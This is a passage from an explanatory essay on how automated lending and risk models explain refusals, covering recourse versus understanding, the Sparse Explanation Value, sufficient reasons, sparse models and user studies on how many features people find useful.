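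Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that a person can know a true fact about what would have changed the result and still miss the core of the decision. This is their answer to the claim that recourse explanations also provide understanding because they state such facts. Their answer requires a way to identify the core reasons, but they admit that they have none and that counterfactuals may be unsuitable for finding them. Identifying the core reasons is hard even for the simple scorecard, where the largest shortfall is in payment history when measured against one average and in card balances when measured against the other.

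Another reply is that people want advice they can use. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not object to giving it, provided the firm also gives the core reasons and labels the advice a recommendation. The lender could then give payment history and length of credit history as its reasons, and add that lowering card balances would be one way to qualify.

Cheon and colleagues defend focusing on recourse by arguing that other goals have their own remedies. For example, firms can address discrimination through audits and less discriminatory models. This fits Wachter and colleagues' view that statistics reveal bias better than individual explanations. However, an audit helps a refused applicant only if someone carries it out and acts on the result.

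The two positions conflict most directly over people who cannot reverse the decision. In an example from Cheon and colleagues, a model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least $60,000, so nobody aged 60 or over can qualify. They suggest that a firm could withhold explanations from such people, so that they don't attempt changes that won't work, and notify the developers or regulators instead. On the understanding-first view, these applicants have an especially strong claim to be told that age was the reason. A US lender could not withhold the explanation, because Regulation B entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons even if they can't act on them.

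## Can a few features truthfully explain a model that uses many?

Whether a list of four features can truthfully explain a decision by a lender's 250-feature model depends partly on the decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks for a large loan and has no credit history. A bank account, a job and a clean criminal record all count in the applicant's favour, but the missing history outweighs them. The missing history therefore accounts for the refusal, however many other features the model considered.

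The paper distinguishes global sparsity, where a model uses few features overall, from decision sparsity, where a few features can account for a particular decision. Global sparsity implies decision sparsity, because no explanation can name more features than the model has. But decision sparsity does not require global sparsity. A model that uses hundreds of features may refuse one applicant over missed payments and another over debts, so that each gets a one-item list of reasons.

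### Switching features one at a time

Sun and colleagues measure decision sparsity with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). They first choose a reference point, usually a typical person who received the better decision. They then combine the applicant with the reference point by giving each feature either the applicant's value or the reference point's. Six features give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, including the two originals. They picture these combinations as the corners of a hypercube, a cube with one dimension for each feature. The applicant and the reference point are at opposite corners, and moving along an edge switches a single feature.

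SEV has two main versions, which start from opposite corners:

- SEV− is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must switch to the reference values to turn the refusal into an approval.
- SEV+ is the smallest number of the reference point's features that must switch to the applicant's values to turn the approval into a refusal.

In symbols, let b be a string with a 1 for each feature that has the applicant's value and a 0 for each feature that has the reference value, and let x_b be the resulting mixture. Then

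SEV− = the fewest zeros in any b for which the model approves x_b

SEV+ = the fewest ones in any b for which the model refuses x_b

The table shows a worked example of the six-feature scorecard, which has a pass mark of 200. The reference point is the average of applicants just above that mark.

| Mixture | Points | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Applicant | 160 | Refuse |
| Applicant, with reference payment history | 190 | Refuse |
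| Applicant, with reference payment history and card balances | 200 | Approve |
| Applicant, with reference payment history and length of credit history | 210 | Approve |
| Reference point | 205 | Approve |
| Reference point, with applicant's payment history | 175 | Refuse |
| Reference point, with applicant's length of credit history | 185 | Refuse |
| Reference point, with applicant's card balances | 195 | Refuse |
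| Reference point, with applicant's time in job | 200 | Approve |

Switching payment history helps the applicant more than any other single switch, but it leaves the score 10 points short. Switching either of two pairs of features is enough, so SEV− is 2. In the other direction, switching any one of three features gets the reference person rejected, so SEV+ is 1.

On an additive scorecard, adding up the largest shortfalls is enough to find SEV−, but when features interact, the search has to try combinations of them. A model with 20 features has 1,048,576 combinations, but only 1,350 of them switch one, two or three features. The search starts with single features and stops when the decision changes, so it is fast when few switches are needed. For boosted trees on the 23-feature FICO data, the median search took about 0.16 seconds. The slowest took 69 seconds, even though Sun and colleagues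 limited the search to six switches, which still allows 145,498 combinations.

No known method avoids this problem for every model. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest set of the SEV+ kind is NP-complete for a common type of neural network. Even finding a set reasonably close to the smallest size is hard in the worst case.

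### How few features do real models need?

Sun and colleagues trained two logistic regressions, a small neural network and boosted trees on several standard datasets. The table gives the range of the four models' averages. COMPAS contains records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the models predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The census models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the intensive care models predict death in hospital.

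| Dataset | Features | Mean SEV− | Mean SEV+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German Credit | 20 | 1.29–1.74 | 1.00–1.10 |
| COMPAS | 7 | 1.13–1.53 | 1.01–1.12 |
| Census income | 14 | 1.13–1.21 | 1.96–2.97 |
| Intensive care | 14 | 1.14–1.21 | 4.27–5.26 |
| FICO | 23 | 2.46–3.58 | 1.00–1.28 |

On German Credit, fewer than two switches were enough on average, although most of the models used all 20 features. SEV− was highest on FICO, where the linear models needed between two and three switches and the boosted trees needed 3.58.

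The two versions of SEV can differ widely for the same model. In the intensive care data, changing one of a patient's readings to a typical survivor's value usually reversed a prediction of death, but four or five of the typical survivor's readings had to be changed to the patient's values before the model predicted death. The pattern was the opposite in the FICO data.

The position of the reference point probably explains much of this. If it is far on the safe side of the cutoff, it takes many bad values to move it across, while a patient or applicant gains a lot from each switch to a reference value. If it is just on the safe side, one bad value can move it across, and an applicant needs most of the reference values to pass. Sun and colleagues moved the FICO reference point closer to the cutoff in their follow-up paper, *Improving Decision Sparsity*. Mean SEV− for one logistic regression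 rose from 2.76 to 4.95, although the model had not changed. SEV therefore depends on the reference point as well as the model, so a low SEV does not show that the model is simple.

The census results support the claim that global sparsity is unnecessary. One logistic regression gave 88 percent of its inputs a weight of zero, and another used nearly all of them. The first had a mean SEV+ of 1.95 and the second 2.30, so dropping most of the inputs shortened the explanations only a little.

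### Training for shorter explanations

Sun and colleagues also train models to have a low SEV. Ordinary training penalises wrong predictions. Their method adds a second penalty, which for SEV− works as follows. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, the computer tries switching each feature to its reference value, one at a time, and keeps the switch that lowers the estimated risk most. If the estimate is still above the cutoff, the excess adds to the penalty. The total to minimise is

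prediction error + C₁ × average of max(lowest risk after one switch, cutoff) + C₂ × penalty for rejecting the reference point

C₁ and C₂ weight the extra terms. The last term is there because SEV− makes no sense if the model would also refuse the reference person.

On the scorecard, the best single switch leaves the applicant 10 points short, so the penalty would favor changing the model. One solution is to raise everyone's points for payment history by 20 percent. The applicant would then have 164 points, and switching payment history from 24 to the new reference value of 60 would bring the total to 200, so SEV− would fall from 2 to 1.

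In the census data, this training brought mean SEV− to about 1 and lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Accuracy fell more on other datasets. For boosted trees on FICO, mean SEV− fell from 3.58 to 1.84 and accuracy from 73 to 69 percent. For a logistic regression predicting hospital readmission among patients with diabetes, SEV− fell from 1.53 to 1.00 and accuracy from 62 to 56 percent. These figures contradict the paper's claim that SEV can fall without sacrificing accuracy. With the same kind of penalty, the follow-up reached a mean SEV− of 1.07 on the readmission data with accuracy still at 62 percent, so some of the earlier loss was avoidable.

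A restricted version of SEV bars certain features from explanations. Sun and colleagues barred age and sex from explanations of a linear model on COMPAS. For 34.4 percent of the people the model labelled high-risk, switching every other feature did not change the prediction, so they had no explanation of this kind. Retraining the model cut this share to 3.35 percent, and accuracy fell from 68 to 65 percent.

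Mean SEV in this test fell from 3.20 to 1.28 after retraining, but that overstates how much the explanations shrank, because the paper counts each person without an explanation as needing all seven features. Excluding those people, the average was already about 1.2 before retraining, so the main gain was that more people could get an explanation.

After retraining, the number of prior offences appeared in almost every explanation. Sun and colleagues regard this feature as more actionable than age or sex, but nobody can undo an old conviction. They suggest counting only offences from the past five years, so that people could lower their count by not reoffending.

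### Closer reference points

One average person can be a poor comparison for many applicants. A young borrower with a single card may have little in common with the typical approved applicant, who might be middle-aged with a mortgage. The follow-up sorts people with favourable predictions into clusters and compares each applicant with the centre of the nearest one. A domain expert can check the centres in advance because there are only a few.

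For boosted trees on FICO, this reduced mean SEV− from 3.58 to 2.06. The median size of the largest change also fell, from 1.81 to 1.08 standard deviations. In the census data, the explanations became slightly longer, going from 1.23 features to 1.39, but the largest change fell from about 18 standard deviations to 2.4. An explanation that requires a change of 18 standard deviations is of little use, so the extra length seems worthwhile.

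Decision trees allow a more exact method. A tree puts each applicant through a series of tests, such as whether they have missed a payment, until they reach an endpoint, or leaf, with a decision. Every leaf that leads to approval can serve as a reference point, and the computer looks for the one the applicant can reach by changing the fewest features. If a different answer to one test on the applicant's path would lead straight to approval, one change is enough.

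Sun and colleagues combined this with a program that lists all the small trees whose accuracy is close to the best possible. They picked the tree with the lowest average SEV− from each list. That average was 1.00 on all seven datasets, so every refused person was one feature away from approval. The result is partly due to the generous choice of reference points, since any approving leaf counts, however unusual the people in it.

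### Faithful to what?

Sun and colleagues call their explanations "completely faithful". This is correct in the sense that the model itself scores every mixture, so no simplified copy of the model can introduce errors. If a lender tells an applicant that two switches would have led to approval, it can run the model to confirm this. But different true statements about the same refusal can leave an applicant with very different impressions.

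As with principal reasons, the choice of reference point can change which features appear. If the lender with the scorecard uses the average of all applicants as the reference, SEV− is still 2 and SEV+ is still 1, but the feature shared by both pairs that reverse the refusal is now card balances instead of payment history. Card balances are also the only feature that, when changed alone to the applicant's value, gets the new reference person refused.

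Even with a fixed reference point, several explanations may be equally short. The paper describes a 19-year-old man whom a COMPAS model labelled high-risk. Reducing his prior offences from three to one would have changed the prediction, and so would reducing his juvenile misdemeanours from two to zero. If a letter has room for only one explanation, somebody has to choose which one to include.

SEV+ also leaves out the applicant's strengths. With the reference point just above the pass mark, card balances, length of credit history and payment history are each a valid one-feature explanation. Giving the reference person the applicant's card balances lowers the score to 195, which is below the pass mark. But the applicant has 15 points more than the reference person for recent applications, and adding this strength raises the score to 210, so the lender approves. The same happens with length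 of credit history. Only payment history still leads to a denial when the applicant's strengths are included, because the reference person with the applicant's payment history, income and recent applications has 195 points.

Using a typical reference point can also hide odd behaviour in the model. For another person in the COMPAS data, the counterfactual method DiCE found that *raising* the number of juvenile crimes from one to five would have produced a low-risk label. Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and prefer the SEV− explanation, which lowers the number of prior offences from two to one. The SEV− explanation is clearly better advice, but a defence lawyer would want to know that the model rates this person as lower risk with more juvenile crimes.

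### Faithful but uninformative

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but give no new information. An extreme example is "The model refused you because its output was a refusal." Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use a similar example to argue for also testing whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model could treat other people, beyond what the decision already revealed.

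Whether a few features can truthfully explain a model depends on what the recipient already knows about it. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function, a counterfactual is uninformative when all it guarantees is the other decision. For any finite sample of other people and any pattern of decisions about them, some model fits both that pattern and the explanation. A counterfactual is more informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because anyone closer to the recipient than the counterfactual must then get the same decision as the recipient. SHAP values are also uninformative in this way if the model could be a tree of any depth.

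The reasoning seems to extend to SEV when features are continuous. An SEV explanation describes only a few corners of one applicant's hypercube, and the predictions of an arbitrarily complicated model could vary in any way between them.

The same explanations become informative when applicants know that the model is simple, for example a tree of limited depth. On the scorecard, more points are always better. If an applicant knows this and learns that switching payment history and length of credit history would have been enough to pass, they can conclude that anyone who does at least as well as the resulting profile on all six features will also pass. A lender could therefore make a short list more useful by adding a sentence about the type of model, without revealing any of its weights.

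Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for everybody only if the model is simple, and they prove one version of this for data in tables. This seriously challenges the idea of explaining a complex model with a few features. It matters less to an applicant who only wants to know about their own case, since "this change would have been enough for you" is true and possibly useful even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

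### How many features guarantee the decision?

Logicians call a set of features a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision whatever values the other features have, which is the stricter standard mentioned earlier. Bassan and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker "baseline" version, in which the set only has to produce the decision when the other features take fixed reference values. SEV+ is the number of features in the smallest baseline reason.

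On the scorecard, the baseline version requires one feature and the strict version requires four, as the comparison with counterfactuals showed. The four can include recent applications, even though this applicant does better than average on that feature, because a perfect record would add another 10 points.

A minimal reason contains no superfluous feature but, as with counterfactuals, is not always the shortest one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that the shortest is generally harder to find. On the scorecard, the five features other than length of credit history together form a minimal reason, but a different set of only four is also sufficient. A lender that stopped at the first minimal reason it found could send a longer letter than necessary.

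Strict sufficient reasons can be very long. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) construct a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. One feature is worth 1,000 points, the other 999 are worth one point each, and the pass mark is 1,250. For someone who answers yes to everything, the smallest sufficient reason contains 251 features: the 1,000-point feature and any 250 others.

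In practice, minimal reasons tend to be shorter than that, though still longer than most notices. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) computed minimal reasons for models that detect attacks on mobile networks. These reasons contained 4 to 6 of 83 features in one dataset, 6 to 15 of 92 in another, and 27 to 41 of 478 in the third. Network traffic is very different from credit records, so these figures show only that the length varies widely.

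*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that critics often find the strict standard too demanding, so researchers have replaced the guarantee with a high probability. In the model with 1,000 features, the big feature alone is enough with a probability above 99.9999 percent if each of the others is set by a fair coin flip. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who asks for a 95 percent reason, a short profile where 95 percent of the applicants who fit it would also be refused.

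Most people could understand that statement, and unlike principal reasons and counterfactuals, it indicates how much the list leaves open. But the percentage depends on who the applicants are. Real features are not independent coin flips, and a lender could get a different figure by counting last year's applicants instead of this year's. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues have a method that quickly finds a reason close to the shortest possible. For decision trees and neural networks, even a good approximation is hard to compute.

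Developers can again make the problem easier by changing the model. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) covers models that add up the outputs of small neural networks, each of which reads a few features. If features interact only within small groups, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason with a number of checks proportional to the model's size. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to produce a short reason along with each prediction. On the ImageNet photographs, these reasons covered under half a percent of the picture, but only 81 percent of them preserved the prediction when the researchers altered the rest, and the network's accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. The researchers could make the reasons more reliable by allowing longer ones.

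### Why not use a sparse model in the first place?

If a lender's model had only five features, most of these difficulties would shrink. The letter could list all five with their points, so nobody would have to choose a reference point or leave anything out. A small decision tree has the further advantage that the tests on an applicant's path are a sufficient reason for the decision.

However, a sparse model may predict less well. The next table compares the test accuracy of boosted trees, which combine 200 small trees, with that of the single small tree Sun and colleagues selected for its low SEV. The accuracies are from their follow-up paper.

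| Dataset | Boosted trees | Single small tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Census income | 87% | 82% |
| COMPAS | 67% | 67% |
| Hospital readmission | 64% | 63% |
| FICO | 72% | 71% |
| German Credit | 75% | 70% |
| Headline sharing | 81% | 77% |
| Intensive care | 90% | 89% |

On four of the seven datasets the difference is one percentage point or less. On FICO, where the larger model was hardest to explain, a lender would lose very little accuracy by switching to the small tree. The German Credit result is less reassuring, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would also have been right 70 percent of the time. These public datasets have at most 33 features before processing, and a bank with hundreds might lose more accuracy by discarding most of them.

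A lender could also keep the large model and publish one short list of tests for all applicants. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) searches for the few yes-or-no tests that best determine a model's predictions on average. With three tests for the German Credit dataset, it chose checking account status, loan duration and savings. Three tests divide applicants into only eight groups, so some people in each group may get a decision that the list would not predict. The list could still help people decide whether to apply, while an explanation sent after a refusal comes too late for that.

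### Should a lender change its model to make it easier to explain?

The case for choosing a model with short explanations is strongest when several models are about equally accurate. The lender has to pick one of them anyway, and picking the one with the shortest explanations does not make applicants worse off as a group. This also avoids the complaint that the explanations give a simplified account of a model that works differently, because the decisions themselves are simpler.

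Using a model with fewer features is harder to justify when accuracy falls. The drop from 73 to 69 percent on FICO means 400 more mistakes for every 10,000 people, including refusing loans to some people who would have repaid them. Those people might prefer the more accurate model, even if the letter explaining its decision were longer.

Individual decisions can change even if overall accuracy does not. On the scorecard, making payment history worth 20 percent more shortens the applicant's explanation. It also raises another applicant's score from 192 points, including 50 for payment history, to 202, which is enough for approval. The lender may have no evidence that this person is a better risk than before. If it then raises the pass mark to keep the number of approvals steady, some people with weaker payment records who would have been approved are rejected.

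Training for a low SEV+ rewards models in which one bad value is enough to refuse an otherwise typical applicant. This makes the refusal letter clear, but it also means that a single mistake in a credit report could get a typical applicant refused. A lender that trains this way should at least compare the new model's decisions with the old one's and check which applicants the old model approved and the new one refuses.

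## How many features do people find useful?

A computer can explain many decisions with one or two features, but that does not show that people benefit from such short explanations. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that researchers had tested only 21 percent of them with users. The true share may be nearer 25 percent, because the survey counts 25 papers with user tests, which is 21 percent of the 117 papers it covered but 25 percent of the 100 methods. Only seven of the methods came with a user study that compared one method with another.

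Keane and colleagues also found no agreement on the ideal number of features. Most papers did not commit to one, and the few that did proposed anything from one or two to between 8 and 30. Researchers mostly defended short explanations by intuition, sometimes briefly citing working memory. The user studies that had shown a general benefit from counterfactuals all used explanations that changed a single feature, so they could not show whether changing two or five would have worked better.

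Later studies have filled part of this gap, some by varying the number of features directly. Habits in the field have changed less. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review, describes evaluation as rather technical and not focused enough on users. In 2026, Markou and colleagues still aimed to change the fewest possible features "to make the explanation more interpretable for the end-user".

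The studies that do involve users often disagree. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, note inconsistent findings on selective and contrastive explanations, both widely regarded by researchers as human-friendly. One likely cause is that studies measure different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving another. For the refused applicant from the six-feature scorecard, a study could measure whether they like the lender's letter, can predict what the model would decide about a friend, notice a mistake, or get the loan when they apply again.

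### Which lengths do people like?

The first direct tests came from a group at the University of Ulm. In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (2020), Förster, Klier and colleagues asked 164 participants to evaluate contrastive explanations from several methods. The group published a second study, *Fostering Human Agency*, the same year. According to Keane and colleagues, this work varied the median number of changed features, and people rated explanations with two or three changes much more highly than those with one.

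These ratings measured what people appreciate in an explanation, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they can do with it. The first study concluded that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. Explanations with two or three changes may have been rated higher than those with one because they were more coherent, not because they changed more features.

The group's next study has the same difficulty. In *Capturing Users' Reality* (2021), Förster, Hühn and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the price range of German houses from 13 features. They used two methods to generate counterfactual houses in a different price range. An adapted version of Wachter's method changed a median of three features, while their own method, designed to produce realistic houses, changed a median of six. In one explanation from their own method, a house built in 1958 moved from the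 €200,000–350,000 range to €600,000–800,000. It gained seven square metres and two parking spaces, its central heating became floor heating, and its condition went from "need of renovation" to "well kept".

Forty-six students judged the results. In 63 percent of pairs, they rated the realistic method's explanation as better suited to explaining the difference in price. Also in 63 percent of pairs, they agreed more strongly that its two houses differed in too many features. This suggests that people can find an explanation too long and still prefer it, but the evidence is weak because neither difference was statistically significant. The students also rated the realistic method's houses as more realistic (1.78 against 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 3), which may explain their preference.

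In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues controlled the number of features more directly. They showed 280 people explanations of credit decisions from a simplified version of the German Credit data. Each explanation contained one, two or three features. The table shows the approximate share of positive answers.

| Features in the explanation | Understandable | Sufficiently detailed |
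|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | under 75% | 35% |
| 2 | over 80% | 50% |
| 3 | over 80%, slightly below two features | 60% |

Understandability peaked at two features, but ratings of detail were still rising at three, the most the experiment tested. Explanations with four or five features might have scored even higher on detail. The percentages are rough, because the same paper reports lower figures for understandability, about 70 to 75 percent, when it groups the answers by type of explanation.

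The peak at two features also combines different patterns from three explanation formats. Plain lists of features, which resemble principal reasons, became more understandable with each added feature. Counterfactuals received similar ratings at every length. A third format, which added an "even if" clause to a counterfactual, became harder to understand as it grew. These results give reason to doubt that the same number of features is ideal for both principal reasons and counterfactuals.

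In a larger test two years later, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. They report in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* that, across all 85, the number of changed features had almost no correlation with the combined rating (below 0.1 in absolute value).

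The results differed across the three subjects. For mushrooms, Liedeker and colleagues report a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they report a preference for fuller explanations, such as those that changed more of the features with high SHAP values. They found no clear pattern for heart disease. The direction of these preferences is uncertain because participants gave 1 for the best explanations and 4 for the worst, and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they did not reverse it, each preference would be the opposite of the one reported. The overall result would be near zero either way. With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large effects within each subject.

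A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also found a notable mismatch between common metrics and the counterfactuals that users preferred. The paper instead proposes a model of how users choose, which predicted their preferred counterfactual 84 percent of the time. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses a survey in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals, with separate questions about completeness and complexity. This separation makes sense because a reader can find an explanation simple and still think it leaves out something important.

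### Can people predict the model?

Fewer features help people predict what a model will do, at least when they can see the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

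In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. Eight weights seem to have been too many for people to combine in their heads.

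*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied explanation length using sets of rules. Participants used the rules to predict which foods or medicines a computer would recommend to an alien, to check a recommendation, or to judge whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the recommendation. The recommendations were for aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each, the repetition of terms, and the number of newly defined concepts. An earlier report from the project, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that any increase in complexity made people slower and less satisfied. The 2019 paper adds that new concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, so the length of an explanation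 is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

Neither set of experiments shows that a short refusal letter helps applicants predict a lender's model. Participants saw complete models or complete sets of rules, so a longer explanation described a more complicated system. A lender that cuts its list from eight reasons to two still uses the same model, and the applicant knows less about it. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, which found that complete explanations were important for understanding accurately how a recommendation system worked. The experiments with apartments and aliens are therefore better evidence for using a sparse model than for sending a sparse explanation of a large one.

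### Do people notice mistakes?

Understanding a model better does not necessarily help people see when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their models added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the odd combination, so the predicted price was much too high. Showing participants the models' weights made them correct this price less. The experiments do not show that participants given a two-feature model corrected the price more or less than those given an eight-feature model.

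People who were busy with the weights probably overlooked the strange apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a message to draw attention to unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. If a lender's letter pointed out an entry that was unusual for the applicant, such as a large balance on a card they rarely used, it might reveal more errors than a letter with more features or numbers.

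People's confidence in a model was also a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, their confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights was a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than in the eight-feature model without visible weights. But they did not follow the two-feature model's predictions more closely, even though following them exactly would have made their own estimates more accurate. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

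According to Lage and colleagues, a 2015 study by Bussone and others of software that advises clinicians found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led users to rely on the software too heavily. Giving short explanations or none avoided this but lowered trust. Measuring trust alone would therefore make the longer explanations look better.

All these people were using a model's advice to make their own judgement, as a loan officer might. An applicant looking for mistakes is more likely to check the lender's facts, such as whether a payment was late. That should be easier than judging whether a prediction is sound, but the applicant can check only the features that the letter mentions or that appear in their credit report.

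### Can people act successfully?

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a refused applicant's situation. Participants played career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. The rejection came with either a counterfactual or "reason codes", a list of the features that had affected the decision most, much like principal reasons.

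Participants then chose up to four courses, each raising one skill by one star. The courses had to get the student accepted on reapplying, and as soon as possible, because the students in the story were struggling to pay their rent. The employer's model had no data on the timetable, just as a lender has none on an applicant's childcare or working hours. In some tasks, the courses the explanation pointed to would take three semesters, but a different selection would have worked in two.

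Participants succeeded at similar rates with both formats. But when the explanation pointed to the slower courses, participants given a counterfactual chose slower plans than participants given reason codes did. Many had focused more on getting the student accepted than on speed. Adding each feature's relative importance to the reason codes brought no significant improvement. In a third experiment, participants given two counterfactuals succeeded more often than those given reason codes, but their plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice.

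Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments. A lender that chose its letter format by asking applicants which they preferred could therefore pick one that left some of them waiting longer for a loan.

One type of explanation can also lead to better decisions than another without helping people predict the model any better. Upadhyay and colleagues describe two studies that used the same task to compare counterfactuals with causal explanations. Warren and others found that counterfactuals were no better at helping people predict the AI's decisions, but Celar and Byrne found that they led people to make more accurate decisions of their own.

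*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an explanation can be both popular and useful. In an online game, people chose plants to feed an alien, with counterfactual advice from one of two methods or no advice. Of the 101 participants, 70 completed the game. One method improved task performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. The study compared methods rather than numbers of features.

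### What about four reasons?

None of these experiments tested the CFPB's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The explanations in the German Credit experiment stopped at three features. The apartment experiments compared two features with eight, but varied the model instead of shortening a list. The students in the internship experiment had only four skills, so a fifth reason was impossible. The advice could be right, but scores for detail were still rising at three features, which gives no indication that readers are close to having enough detail, particularly if they receive a plain list.

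None of these studies used real adverse action notices or followed real applicants after a refusal. The internship experiment came closest, but it made acting on the letter unusually easy. Participants knew that one course added exactly one star, and they were planning for somebody else. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" has no comparable list of options and may not know whether anything can be done. Researchers have also studied wording and layout in the laboratory. For instance, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, examined how the type and presentation of counterfactuals affect lay people's understanding.

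These experiments therefore leave open how many applicants read their notices, order their credit report, dispute an entry or apply again. A lender could study this by randomly assigning applicants to receive letters with two, four or eight reasons and recording what they did over the following year. It would need to count corrected errors as well as later approvals.

### Why might the best number vary?

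The type of data probably explains some of the disagreement about length. Keane and colleagues expect the best number of features for a table of facts about a person to differ from that for text or images. The papers they cite for the range of 8 to 30 features include Martens and Provost's work on document classifiers, where each feature is a word. A reader may recognise twenty words from a web page as a single topic, but twenty facts from a credit file have much less in common. In a photograph, the natural unit may be a patch of neighbouring pixels.

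Knowledge of the subject also affects how people use explanations. Upadhyay and colleagues summarise a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations that listed features improved people's understanding of a model that predicted reoffending, a familiar subject, but had no such effect for a model that predicted forest cover, an unfamiliar one. Expertise can also lead people to disregard an explanation. In a study by Yacoby and others, judges at first misinterpreted counterfactuals about a defendant's risk and ended up ignoring them in favour of their own experience. Most of the rating studies recruited members of the public online, many of them with degrees. In the 2026 study of counterfactuals, 78 percent of participants had a higher education qualification, so a typical group of refused borrowers might want a different amount of detail.

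Grouping related features shortens the list, but the group's name may be a new concept for the reader. In the experiments about aliens, new concepts affected people more than repeated terms did. A first-time borrower might understand three plain entries about a credit card faster than the single entry "revolving utilization".

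## What does omission cost the person, and who decides what is omitted?

A lender may refuse an applicant who has followed its advice exactly, because the applicant has also changed a feature that the lender never mentioned. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that uses only income and length of employment. The lender advises a refused applicant to increase their income by a stated amount. The applicant does so by moving to a better-paid job, but this cuts their length of employment, and the lender refuses them again. If the applicant had stayed with the same employer, a smaller raise could have been enough, because their length of employment would have grown too.

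The same thing can happen on the six-feature scorecard, where the pass mark is 200. The lender's counterfactual includes only card balances, where 70 points instead of 30 would have been enough to pass. The applicant might then take a new job to pay off the cards faster.

| Feature | At the refusal | After paying off the cards | After also changing jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 20 | 20 | 20 |
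| Card balances | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Income | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Time in job | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Recent applications | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Total** | **160** | **200** | **185** |

The applicant has done everything in the letter and is still 15 points short. The table leaves income at 45 points, but a higher salary might not help enough. A salary that earned 55 points would bring the total to 195, still 5 points short. Only a salary that earned the full 60 points would make up for the points lost on time in the job.

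The counterfactual was true as long as every other feature stayed the same. But the lender did not name those other features, so the applicant could not have known that a new job was a risk. Principal reasons would have been only slightly safer, because a list of four would have included time in job as a weakness but a list of two would not.

Neither format would include recent applications, on which this applicant does better than average. An applicant may well try several other lenders after a refusal, and those applications could reduce the 35 points. Short lists concentrate on weaknesses, so they tend to leave out the strengths that people need to protect.

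### Features to change and features to keep

*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) divides the features in a counterfactual into those the person should change and those they should keep as they are. It then studies what happens when either kind changes through bad luck.

If a setback affects a feature the person set out to change, they can recover by doing more of the same. Suppose an unexpected bill means the applicant's card balances earn 60 points instead of 70. The total is 190, so the lender refuses, but the applicant can still make up the missing 10 points by paying off the rest. When the lender has given the smallest sufficient change, any setback of this kind leads to a refusal because there is no margin.

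A setback to a feature that should have stayed the same can be permanent. Virgolin and Fracaros give the example of a loan model that uses inflation. If inflation jumps after the lender gives its advice, the applicant cannot bring it down. Lost time in a job is less serious, but the applicant can regain it only by waiting.

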